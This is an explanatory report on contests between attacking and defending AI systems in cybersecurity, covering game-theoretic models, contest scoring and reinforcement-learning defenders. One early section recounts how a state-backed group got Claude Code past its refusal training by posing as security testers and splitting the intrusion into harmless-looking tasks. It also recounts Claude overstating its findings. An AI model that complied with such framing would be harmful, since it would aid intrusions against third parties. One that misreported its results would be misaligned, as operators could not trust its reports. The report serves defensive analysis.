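# AI against AI in cyber defence: modelling, testing and judging the contest between attacking and defending systems

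## Where attacking and defending AI systems meet

Cyber defence means keeping computers and the data on them usable by their owners and inaccessible to everyone else. Defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems, watch for signs of a break-in and clean up after one. Attackers and defenders have both used automated tools for decades, but AI systems now carry out long stretches of the work themselves, and part of the contest is between AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that evidence of AI in real attacks has grown since early 2025.

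Security practitioners call the attacker red and the defender blue, terms borrowed from military exercises. Either side may use an agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to what they return. A language model on its own only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results.

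### One intrusion from start to finish

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the operation. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful.

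People chose the targets. To get past Claude's training, which should have made it refuse, they posed as employees of security firms running legitimate tests, and their harness split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked routine.

Claude then carried out reconnaissance, mapping the targets' networks and cataloguing hundreds of services while working on several victims in parallel. A defender's task at this stage is hardening, which mostly means reducing what an attacker can find by switching off unneeded services, restricting accounts, and closing off machines that don't need to be reachable from the internet.

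Next the agent looked for a way in. In one example it found a flaw in a web-facing system, wrote an exploit (an input or program that makes a software flaw do what the attacker wants) and checked that it worked. This took Claude one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Defenders counter an exploit with a patch, a repair that removes the flaw while keeping the software's legitimate functions, but patches are often not installed in time. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, found such a delay when it investigated a 2024 intrusion at a federal agency, with no reported AI involvement. The intruders entered on 11 July through a flaw in a public-facing server, even though its developers had released a fix in June, according to the timeline that the security firm Anvilogic reproduces from CISA.

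Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tested which systems they opened, and moved from machine to machine. At this stage the defender depends on detection, and many organisations run detectors, which are machine-learned classifiers that mark files, network traffic or behaviour as malicious or harmless. Stolen passwords make an intruder harder to detect, because a login with a stolen password looks much like any other. A person or an automated system also has to act on the alert. At the federal agency, the monitoring software flagged an intruder's tool on 15 July, four days after the break-in, but nobody saw the alert and the intrusion went unnoticed for three weeks.

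The last stage for GTG-1002 was data theft. Against one victim, Claude logged into a database, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. Claude worked for two to six hours, and human review took 5 to 20 minutes. A defender who has noticed the attack by this stage must respond by disconnecting machines, cancelling the stolen passwords and blocking outgoing traffic. All of these can also stop legitimate users from working, so the defender has to weigh the effect on availability. Rehearsing the response helps, but CISA found that the federal agency had never tested its plan.

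The defender then moves to recovery, restoring clean systems and making sure the intruder cannot get back in. The hidden account could allow a return. Other teams might also have access, because Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 handed its lasting access to them.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests to Claude, and it is the only source for the figure, so the exact share should be treated with some caution. Anthropic also reports that Claude often overstated its results, offering passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Sustained activity on their Claude accounts eventually exposed the operators, and Anthropic closed the accounts over the following ten days. A company that supplies the attacking model can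 evidently also act as a defender, with a view of the attack that the victims do not have.

### The ATT&CK catalogue

To compare intrusions, defenders need common names for what intruders do. They usually take these from ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups actions by the reasons for them, which it calls tactics, such as Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Credential Access, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration. Each tactic contains techniques, which are particular ways of achieving it. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks. Older studies use 14 tactics because they predate the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), which split Defense Evasion into Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking the security tools).

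The ATT&CK catalogue is better at recording which steps an attacker took than at showing who, or what, chained them together. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity into ATT&CK's categories. About 69 percent of the accounts had used Claude to develop attack tools, and only 6.5 percent had used it for lateral movement inside a network. GTG-1002 received the highest possible score on Anthropic's risk scale, yet its profile of 30 techniques looked like that of dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed from them in its harness, which let the agent chain the steps together and choose the next one itself, a capability for which ATT&CK had no entry. MITRE's October release did add AI-enabled techniques, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

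The sample is limited to people whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail to classify. Even so, the number of ATT&CK techniques an attacker uses clearly doesn't measure how autonomous the attacker is.

### Three kinds of contest

AI meets AI at three different points in an intrusion like this one, and researchers study each with its own methods.

At the smallest scale, the attacker and the detector compete over single inputs. In evasion, the attacker alters malicious files or traffic to get them past the detector, but the altered versions must still do their harm. Researchers count how many malicious inputs pass. They must also report the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs wrongly marked as malicious, because otherwise a detector that blocks everything would look perfect.

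An exploit writer competes with a repairer when one tries to exploit a flaw in a program and the other tries to remove it without breaking the program. The judge needs working exploits to run against the patch and tests for the program's ordinary functions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its AI Cyber Challenge on similar tasks.

The live-network contest sets an intruding agent against a defending one. Both act over many steps with only a partial view, and each changes the situation for the other. In a 2025 experiment of this kind, language-model agents attacked and defended identical machines. Such contests need a safe setting, such as a cyber range, which is an isolated copy of a realistic network built for exercises and tests. Much research uses lighter alternatives. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two: a simulated network exists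 only as code that tracks states and transitions, while an emulated one consists of virtual machines running together as a network.

It would be convenient if a win in one contest implied a win in the others. It doesn't, for fairly concrete reasons.

An excellent detector can do worse than a mediocre one, depending on how many tries the attacker gets and how many steps the attack takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 2 percent of altered files. If an attacker can submit 100 variants and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Suppose instead that a defender on a live network catches each step of an intrusion only half the time. If the intruder needs five steps and one catch is enough to stop it, the intruder succeeds about 3 percent of the time. An intruder with a stolen password may not have to show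 the detector a malicious file at all. Vyas and colleagues leave intrusion detection out of their definition of automated cyber defence because it involves no automated response.

There is a similar gap between repairing software and defending a network. The fix for the federal agency's server existed before the intruders arrived, but the agency still failed to keep them out of its network. Conversely, a defending agent may stop an intruder by disconnecting a machine whose flaw nobody ever repairs. This counts as a successful defence of the network, although it makes the machine unavailable, but it provides no evidence about patching. Skill at writing exploits also doesn't make an agent a competent intruder, since it must also find its way around a network and recognise which of its findings are real.

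### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

Most public contests in this field descend from capture the flag, a hacking competition with two main formats. In the jeopardy format, teams solve separate puzzles, and each solution reveals a hidden string of text, the flag, which earns points. In the attack/defence format, each team receives the same flawed services and must keep its own copies running and patched while breaking into everyone else's. The jeopardy format mostly tests attack, while attack/defence makes teams divide their effort between attacking and defending against opponents who react.

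Machines competed in the attack/defence format in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DARPA wanted automatic systems that could reason about software flaws, write patches and deploy them in real time. More than 100 teams registered, and seven machines reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. An air gap cut the machines off from human help. DARPA (2016) called it the first all-machine hacking tournament.

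Each machine received compiled programs it had never seen, without their source code. It had to find the flaws, write replacement programs that fixed them, and show that it could exploit the same flaws in its rivals' copies. It could do this by crashing a rival's copy in a precisely controlled way, which represented taking over the computer, or by reading four bytes from a protected page of memory, which represented stealing a secret. The machines could also download each other's patched programs and look for ways to get around the patches. The contest lasted 96 rounds.

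Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they designed. For every service in every round:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the replacement program failed functional tests or used over 5 percent more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke the service and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals against whom the machine's exploit worked. The three scores were multiplied, so a machine with full availability, a service no rival broke and an exploit that worked against three rivals earned 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 points, out of a possible 4.

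Replacing a program took it offline for a round, with an availability of zero. Ignoring the bonus for exploits, a team that patched a service nobody had broken lost 2 points, and gained nothing unless a rival would later have found the flaw. Patching a service already under successful attack lost the team only 1 point and earned it an extra point in every round after that. Rivals proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, so waiting for an attack was the better policy. Several teams lost points by patching early, and at least two badly slowed their own services with faulty replacements.

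*The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) calculates from the published scores that a machine that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points. Only two of the seven finalists scored more: the winner, Mayhem, with 270,042, and the runner-up, Xandra, with 262,036. The other five scored less. Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly.

The 258,500 figure may be somewhat too high, since fuzyll could count only exploits that had worked against at least one competitor, and a few that failed against patched programs might have worked against an unpatched one. But the problem is real. The qualifying round avoided it because the organisers ran their own known exploits against every entry, so doing nothing scored zero. Price and colleagues concede that keeping those exploits in the final might have given the machines more reason to defend. Fuzyll is less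 critical of the organisers and attributes the result to the difficulty of the task. Either way, contest organisers should work out what an idle entry would score before they announce a winner.

*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes how Mayhem, built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, combined fuzzing and symbolic execution. Both methods are older than language models, and Mayhem was not one. Fuzzing runs a program on altered inputs until something breaks. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would make the program reach a given point. Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67 percent of Mayhem's bugs, often after symbolic execution had reached a promising part of the code. Mayhem also tested its patches for lost speed and function, and could keep using the flawed original if a patch reduced either too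 much.

The victory earned ForAllSecure $2 million and Mayhem a place against human teams in the DEF CON hacking conference's own attack/defence contest, which began the next day. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, said beforehand that anything better than last place would be shocking. Mayhem came last of 15, with 72,047 points against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, according to the organisers, LegitBS (2016). However, it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Brumley, who also mentored the winning human team, recalls that Mayhem produced an exploit for a line of code that those players suspected was vulnerable but could not exploit. He thought people still had better intuition and were better at inventing new kinds of attack.

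Agents built on language models have since carried out most of a real espionage campaign. Guru and colleagues rate Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. DEF CON barred fully or mainly autonomous teams from its 2026 qualifying round.

### What "framework" means

Papers in this field often present "frameworks", a word that covers at least four things. It can mean a mathematical model that sets out the players, their possible moves and their payoffs, from which one can derive a best strategy. It can mean a training environment, software in which agents practise by trial and error, which Vyas and colleagues call a "gym". It can mean a test protocol, such as the Cyber Grand Challenge's rules and scoring formula. It can also mean rules for deployment, which set out what a defending agent may do on a working network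 and when it must ask a person. ATT&CK is also called a framework, and Anthropic uses the word for GTG-1002's harness.

The differences matter when someone claims that a framework "works". A strategy can be optimal in a model that leaves out half the network, and an agent can master a gym whose simulated machines don't behave like real ones. A high score under a test protocol depends on what the protocol rewards, as the results of five of the seven finalists in Las Vegas showed. None of these results establishes whether an agent should be allowed to disconnect a hospital's server.

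## Modelling the contest as a game

Calculating a good defence requires first specifying the players, what each can do and see, when each moves, and what each outcome is worth to each player. Game theorists call this specification a game. A computer can often solve a small game in milliseconds, so most of the difficulty lies in specifying the right one.

### Two routes to a database

Suppose an intruder has a foothold in a company's network and wants to reach its database. Route A leads from the entry point to the database through machines a1 and a2. Route B leads there through a single machine, b1. Once per shift, the defender has time to inspect either a1 or b1, and catches the intruder if the intruder is on that machine at the time.

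A defender and an intruder each choose between two actions without seeing the other's choice. The payoff is the chance that the defender catches the intruder, which the defender wants to raise and the intruder wants to lower. The non-zero figures below come from the Cut-the-Rope model, which is explained later.

| | Intruder takes A | Intruder takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects a1 | 0.316 | 0 |
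| Defender inspects b1 | 0 | 0.400 |

The defender shouldn't settle on one machine. If the defender always inspects b1, an intruder who works this out will take route A and escape every time. The way out is a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. If the defender inspects a1 with probability x, the chance of a catch is 0.316x on route A and 0.400(1 − x) on route B. The intruder will take whichever route has the lower figure, so the defender does best by making them equal:

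0.316x = 0.400(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.56

The defender should therefore inspect a1 about 56 percent of the time, and will catch the intruder about 17.6 percent of the time on either route. The same calculation for the intruder gives a 56 percent chance of taking route A. Neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The defender inspects a1 more often because inspections work less well there, and if it inspected a1 any less, route A would become the safer choice for the intruder.

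These figures assume simultaneous play, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. If the intruder knows the defender's 56:44 split, perhaps after watching for months, but not today's choice, the catch rate stays at 17.6 percent. If the intruder also learns today's choice, the rate falls to zero. If the defender sees the intruder's route before choosing, the intruder's best option is A, and the rate rises to 31.6 percent.

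In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, one side commits first and the other responds. In the versions used to protect physical infrastructure, the defender leads by committing to a mixed strategy. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) argues that two stages are too few to describe an attacker who stays hidden and keeps coming back.

A defender may also lack information about the opponent itself, not just its moves, such as where in the network the intruder already is. Modellers usually treat this as a Bayesian game, in which they assign a probability to each possibility and the defender chooses a strategy that accounts for all of them, weighted by probability.

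The two-route game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses, but most real contests are general-sum. Inspecting a machine may mean taking it offline, which hurts the defender without helping the intruder, much as replacing a program in the Cyber Grand Challenge made a team's service unavailable for a round. Suppose inspecting b1 hurts the defender as much as losing 0.05 of a catch. The intruder still cares only about escaping, so the defender still needs the 56:44 split to make both routes equally risky. The intruder's strategy changes instead, with route A now taken only 49 percent of the time, which is hard to guess without doing the algebra.

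### FlipIt and the timing of moves

The two-route game does not model when to act. A defender who changes a stolen password regains the account, but only until the intruder steals the new one, and often neither side knows who is in control. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) reduced this to a game with one button per player. Most of them worked at the security company RSA, which had suffered a long, stealthy intrusion.

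Pressing the button gives a player control of the resource, which might be a password, a server or an entire network. A light flashes if the press changed the owner, so a player finds out about a loss of control only by paying to undo it. The players can't see each other's presses. Each tries to maximise

benefit = share of time in control − average cost of moves per unit of time

The two players' benefits add up to one minus everything they both spend. Both would gain if both spent less, so the game is general-sum. *QFlip* (2019), which trains a learning program to play FlipIt, also classes it as general-sum. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) calls FlipIt zero-sum, which doesn't fit the original payoff.

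In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals after a random start. Suppose the attacker steals the password every 10 days and the defender resets it every 20. Each reset keeps the attacker out for 5 days on average, so the defender has sole control a quarter of the time. If the defender resets the password every 5 days, each theft gives the attacker only 2.5 days on average, and the defender's share rises to three quarters. If a theft costs the attacker more than 2.5 days of control are worth, the attacker would do better to give up.

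Van Dijk and colleagues show more generally that a defender whose moves have a low enough cost can move so often that the attacker drops out. In the equilibrium of the regular-interval game, the player with the higher cost per move always gets a benefit of zero. They conclude that defenders should keep the cost of resets and reinstallations low, for instance by running servers as virtual machines, which are easy to rebuild from a clean copy.

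Regular schedules fail against an attacker who can find out when the defender last moved. The attacker steals the new password just after each reset and keeps it for almost the full 5 days. The defender can prevent this by drawing the waiting times from an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last move doesn't help predict the next one. The attacker then does best by moving at regular intervals and ignoring when the defender last moved. In experiments, the defender did even better by adding a fixed pause before each random wait.

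Passwords also show how unequal the two sides' information can be. An attacker can try to log in to check whether a stolen password still works, but a defender who resets a password doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen it.

Researchers have since extended FlipIt in several ways. FlipThem, as *FlipDyn in Graphs* summarises it, has several resources, and the attacker must take all of them or any one, depending on the version. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds an insider and turns the regular-interval game into a Bayesian one.

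### Cut-the-Rope

FlipIt rewards time in control, but an attacker may need only a few minutes to do damage. *Cut-The-Rope* (Rass, König and Panaousis, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who briefly controls the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. Another attacker might spend months in a decoy system and do no harm. In the *Cut-The-Rope* game, the defender therefore tries to keep the intruder away from one vital asset.

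The game takes place on an attack graph, a diagram whose nodes are footholds in a system and whose links are the steps an attacker can take between them. The attacker leaves a hidden way back in at each node it reaches, and this trail is called the rope. The defender inspects one node at a time, for example by changing its passwords, scanning it for malware or reinstalling it. As *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes it, a successful inspection sends the attacker back to an earlier node, and the attacker has to break into the cleaned one again.

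Defenders work in shifts, while attackers can move at any hour. The model represents this with an attack rate λ, the average number of steps the intruder takes between inspections. The actual number of steps, k, is random and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent events that occur at a steady average rate:

f(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

Suppose the intruder starts at node θ and follows path π. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, give the probability that the intruder is at node c when the inspection comes as

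P(c) = f(steps from θ to c) / sum of f(steps from θ to x) over every node x on π

The division is necessary because the path ends at the target, so the intruder can't take more steps than the path has. With λ = 2, the values of f for zero to three steps are 0.135, 0.271, 0.271 and 0.180. On route A they add up to 0.857. Since a1 is one step from the entry, P(a1) = 0.271/0.857 = 0.316. Route B has only two steps, so its sum is 0.677 and P(b1) = 0.271/0.677 = 0.400.

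If the defender inspects each node c with probability σ(c), the overall chance of a catch is

U(σ, π, θ) = sum of σ(c) × P(c) over every node c the defender may inspect

and the defender's best strategy is

σ* = arg min over σ of [ max over π and θ of (1 − U(σ, π, θ)) ]

For each possible inspection plan, the defender finds the path and starting point that give the intruder the best chance of escaping, then chooses the plan for which that chance is lowest. Game theorists call this a minimax solution. In the two-route network, it is the 56:44 split, with an escape rate of 82.4 percent.

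That calculation assumes the defender knows the entry point. If the intruder might already be on a2, which the defender can't inspect, then in the worst case no inspection catches the intruder, and every plan looks equally hopeless. Rass and colleagues avoid this by giving each starting point a probability instead of assuming the worst.

The 82.4 percent escape rate is also higher than the rate at which the intruder reaches the database, because most intruders who escape are still on their way there. In the 2019 version, the payoff is the chance of reaching the target, and inspecting any node on the intruder's path stops the intruder from reaching it in that round. Without an inspection on its route, the intruder would reach the database 21 percent of the time on A and 40 percent on B, the shorter route. Solving the two-route game with this payoff almost reverses the advice. The defender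 should inspect a1 34 percent of the time and b1 66 percent, which limits the intruder's chance of reaching the database to 13.8 percent. With the 56:44 split, an intruder on route B would reach it 22.4 percent of the time. A defender who mainly wants to protect the database should use the 2019 payoff.

The choice of payoff can also change where on a path the defender should inspect. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) gives two rules for Cut-the-Rope: the defender should guard the smallest set of nodes that every path must cross, and on any one path should inspect as close to the target as possible. Under the 2026 catch formula with λ = 2, the best place to inspect on a long path is one or two steps from the entry, because the intruder is probably there.

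Rass and colleagues give an example with ten nodes and eight attack paths, all of which cross one node just before the target. If the defender may inspect anything, the solution is to inspect that node every time, and the intruder has about a 0.1 percent chance of ending the round at the target. If the defender may inspect only certain file-transfer and remote-login connections, it has to randomise, and the intruder's chance rises to 14.6 percent. Anyone who quotes an equilibrium from such a model should say what the defender was allowed to inspect.

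### Generative Cut-the-Rope

An attack graph has to be drawn before the game can be solved, and drawing it can take experts hours or days. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had a language model draw the graph, then gave the game's solution to the attacking or defending agents. They call the system Generative Cut-the-Rope. Seven of the paper's nine authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and the language model they tested. Rass is one of the other two.

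While an agent works, the harness logs its commands and their results. A language model reads the log and writes a graph of 4 to 25 nodes. Ordinary code then tidies the graph, for example by discarding paths that loop, and a solver computes the equilibrium in under 5 milliseconds. The system turns the result into short written advice, called the digest, and inserts it into the agent's standing instructions. It repeats this process about every five interactions, or roughly 80 tool calls.

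The logs don't contain the probability that each step succeeds, so the system uses an effort score instead, based on the number of messages, the amount of text and the amount of money between a node and the next vulnerable one. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score means more effort or less, though the formula gives the highest scores to the easiest steps. Either way, the score measures how much work one agent did on one occasion, which may be a poor guide to how hard the step would be for a different attacker.

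The graphs were fairly good. On logs from five real bug hunts, language models found 70 to 90 percent of the key nodes that human experts had marked. The models took less than a minute per log, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes.

For one of the five hunts, the expert's graph and those of all five language models had only a single attack path, which left little for game theory to analyse. The software calculated a 0 percent success rate for the attacker. That doesn't follow from the paper's catch formula, which would give a catch rate of 40 percent and an escape rate of 60 percent if route B were the only route. A result of zero does fit the 2019 payoff, so the software may be solving a different game from the one in the paper.

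Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then ran an attacking agent 44 times on a cyber range containing Shellshock, a well-known flaw from 2014. The agent had 40 minutes to retrieve a flag. It succeeded in 2 of 15 runs without advice (13.3 percent), 3 of 15 with a digest assembled from a fixed template (20.0 percent), and 6 of 14 with a digest written by a language model (42.9 percent). The paper's abstract reports that adding the digest raised success from 20.0 to 42.9 percent, but the 20.0 percent comes from runs that already had the template digest.

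The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, a gap at least as large as the one between 2 of 15 and 6 of 14 would appear about 11 percent of the time even if advice made no difference. For the gap between 20.0 and 42.9 percent, the figure is about 25 percent.

The bigger problem is that no runs left out the equilibrium but still had a language model review the agent's progress and suggest what to do next. Such runs would have helped to separate the effect of the review from that of the game theory. The template also passed on an equilibrium but produced just one more success than no advice, so the improvement with the other digest may have come from the review alone. The range also had no defending agent, so these runs can't show that the advice works against an opponent.

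Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues held attack/defence matches on two challenges, cowsay and pingpong, both rated "very easy". Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent. The table gives the percentage of matches that the team in the left-hand column won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Team | Opponent | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker guided | No guidance | 33.3 / 42.9 | 19.0 / 23.8 |
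| Only the defender guided | No guidance | 57.1 / 28.6 | 25.0 / 15.0 |
| Both guided, separate graphs | No guidance | 52.9 / 23.5 | 13.6 / 31.8 |
| Both guided, shared graph | No guidance | 38.1 / 33.3 | 52.4 / 28.6 |
| Both guided, shared graph | Both guided, separate graphs | 55.0 / 15.0 | 42.9 / 14.3 |

The paper reports 25 matches per pairing, which would make every percentage a multiple of 4, but the published figures fit 17 to 22 matches. If so, the shared-graph team's 38.1 percent wins and 33.3 percent losses in cowsay correspond to 8 wins and 7 losses. A team that guided only its defender did better there, with about 12 wins and 6 losses. So the paper's conclusion that shared guidance performs best in both challenges is too strong.

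The most convincing result comes from the direct match between shared and separate guidance. Over the two challenges, the team with shared guidance won about 20 times and lost about 6, which would be unlikely by luck alone. However, its attacker and defender shared their working context as well as the graph, and the shared context alone might explain the difference. Guiding only the attacker didn't help in either challenge, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that guided attackers fixated on paths that had stopped working.

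### Models with many attackers or many targets

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary game to study how attacks spread or die out among many organisations, which a game between one attacker and one defender can't show. Players copy others who seem to be doing better, rather than calculating an equilibrium, and the modeller watches which strategies spread. Each player chooses whether to attack others and whether to defend itself, which makes four strategies. AI appears in the model mainly as a higher value of p, the probability that a defence stops an attack.

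An attack costs the attacker c and brings in b if it succeeds. Against a defended target the attacker can expect

b(1 − p) − c

so attacking stops paying once p exceeds 1 − c/b. If an attack costs a fifth of what it brings in, defences have to stop more than 80 percent of attacks. If AI cuts the cost to a twentieth, they have to stop more than 95 percent.

Bashir and colleagues modelled a population of 100 in which any member could interact with any other. Attackers and defenders coexisted over a wide range of attack costs and defence strengths. They compared this with a population of 10,000 on a square grid, where members interacted only with their four nearest neighbours. On the grid, members who defended themselves and attacked nobody formed clusters and dominated a much larger part of the range. Bashir and colleagues conclude that organising AI defenders into local networks could make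 systems more secure without any extra incentive to defend.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. In the model, a member that defends itself collects a benefit larger than the cost of defending, even if nobody attacks. An undefended member that nobody attacks gets nothing, although it has suffered no breach. The payoffs therefore make defence worthwhile when no neighbour attacks, whereas many real organisations would see it as money wasted. The model also draws its attackers from the same population as its defenders, so an attacker that sees a neighbour prosper by defending may switch sides, which a ransomware gang seems unlikely to do.

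Some of the defenders' advantage on the grid could come from differences between the two populations other than their neighbourhoods. The grid had 100 times as many members, which reduces the role of chance. Its members also added up their payoffs from four neighbours, while those in the mixed population averaged theirs. Adding makes the differences in payoff larger, and larger differences make members copy success more reliably.

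Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, reach a gloomier conclusion. They simulate 100 rounds of ransomware attacks, in which one attacker encrypts the files of up to nine targets and demands payment. This is a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader. The attacker picks the targets that look profitable and sets a ransom, which it raises by 10 percent after a payment and lowers by 10 percent after a refusal. Every player has an "AI level" that changes from round to round, and the chance that an attack succeeds is

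1 − e^(−attacker's AI level / target's AI level)

In the run Li and Liao present, the attacker's funds grew overall. The attacker kept a higher AI level than two of the targets throughout and overtook four others that had started ahead of it. The other three targets finished with a higher level than the attacker. Li and Liao think the attacker probably gains because it learns from its dealings with all nine targets, while each target learns only from attacks on itself.

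This is plausible, but they don't report a version in which the targets pool their experience, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect. In their published update rule, a player's past success only multiplies a random number between −0.5 and 0.5. If that number is equally likely to be positive or negative, experience magnifies good and bad luck alike and doesn't speed up learning on average.

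The success formula explains the attacker's profits more simply. When both sides have the same AI level, the attack works 63 percent of the time, and a target needs a level 1.44 times the attacker's to cut that to 50 percent. An attack costs 20 percent of the value of the target's data, and the ransom can rise to nearly the full value. With a ransom that high, attacks remain profitable until fewer than about one in five succeeds, which requires the target's AI level to be about 4.5 times the attacker's. The formula therefore implies that a large enough lead would remove the financial incentive to attack, although Li and Liao write that attackers will always have one, however advanced the defenders' AI.

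The two models also make opposite assumptions about whether defenders learn from one another. Bashir and colleagues let members copy a successful neighbour's defence, while Li and Liao make every target learn alone. Li and Liao justify this by pointing out that breached organisations often keep the details to themselves, while criminal groups share tools. It would be useful to measure how quickly a defence that works at one organisation spreads to others, because neither simulation can establish this.

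### Guessed payoffs and irrational opponents

The defender has to estimate the attack rate λ, as Rass and colleagues acknowledge. *Game-theoretic APT defense* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2023) extends the model to movement patterns other than the Poisson one. An AI intruder that works around the clock could easily be faster than the defender expects.

If the defender of the two-route network plans for λ = 2 but the intruder advances at λ = 4, the 56:44 split catches an intruder on route A only 9.4 percent of the time, about half the expected 17.6 percent. The best possible split for λ = 4 would catch the intruder only 10.9 percent of the time. In this example, misjudging λ makes the predicted catch rate badly wrong but leaves the defender's split close to the best available.

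Leaving a route off the graph is a worse mistake. If the database has a third entrance that the defender doesn't know about, an intruder who finds it escapes every time, whatever the split between a1 and b1. This is a concern for graphs that a language model has drawn from a log. They missed 10 to 30 percent of the experts' key nodes, and a log only covers places the agent has visited. Real networks also gain and lose machines all the time, which is one reason to doubt that defending them is a single fixed game. The intruder's map may be wrong as well, and defenders can use decoys to make it less accurate.

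An irrational opponent poses little problem for a defender who plays the minimax strategy in a zero-sum game. With the 56:44 split, the defender catches 17.6 percent of intruders on either route, whether they choose it by careful reasoning, by habit or by mistake. The minimax strategy protects against the worst case, so an opponent who plays badly can't do better against it than one who plays well.

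General-sum games offer no such protection. In FlipIt, a defender can drive the attacker out by moving fast enough, but only if the attacker weighs the resources each move uses against what it gains. A state-backed group may not care much about the resources, and an agent that overstates its own results, as Claude did for GTG-1002, may carry on because it rates its attacks as successful. Evolutionary models also depend on how strongly players respond to differences in payoff, which Bashir and colleagues set with a parameter called selection intensity. When it is very low, all four strategies are about equally common, whatever the payoff from attacking.

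A defender who plays the minimax strategy against a predictable opponent misses a chance to catch more attackers, and agents built on the same model and harness may well be predictable. If a defender has seen such agents take route B nine times out of ten, inspecting b1 every time would catch 36 percent of them, about twice the equilibrium rate. But once the attackers notice and switch to route A, a defender who still inspects only b1 catches none.

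## Training attackers and defenders against each other in simulated networks

The games in the previous section were solvable because someone had listed every route and payoff, which nobody can do for a large working network. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for a full list by having an agent act in a simulated network, receive a score, and gradually shift towards actions that scored well. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, describe it as the main method for building autonomous network defenders over the past five years. They know of no defender trained this way that protects a production network.

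### Learning from a score

CAGE Challenge 2, a 2022 competition, is a convenient example because its network is small. The network has 13 hosts (computers) that support a factory, and the attacker starts with control of one of them.

The state is the full condition of the simulated network at one moment, including which hosts the attacker controls. The defender receives only a partial observation of the state, which in CAGE 2 is a string of 52 bits, four per host, with some information about what the attacker has done there. It then picks one of 145 actions, such as analysing a host, removing malicious software, restoring a host from a clean copy or planting a decoy service. The attacker also acts, the simulator updates the state, and the defender receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 of these steps, after which the network resets.

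The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) sets it to 0.97, so a penalty 100 steps away counts less than 5 percent as much as an immediate one. The paper uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in this field. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

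The agent has no idea what a network is for, so the reward has to tell it how much a break-in matters compared with an outage. Consider a small reward function:

r = −(hosts the attacker controls) − w × (hosts offline)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has ten hosts. If the defender does nothing, the attacker controls four of them on average. A defender that responds only to real infections leaves the attacker with half a host on average and keeps one host offline for repair. The average reward per step depends on the availability weight w:

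| Policy | w = 0.05 | w = 1 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Shut everything down | −0.5 | −10 | −40 |
| Respond to real infections | −0.55 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

The agent learns to switch off the whole network when w = 0.05 and to let the attacker in when w = 4. Responding to real infections is the best of the three policies for any weight between about 0.06 and 3.5, but this range depends on the attacker. If a milder attacker would control only one host when left alone, and the other figures stay the same, doing nothing becomes the best policy at any weight above 0.5.

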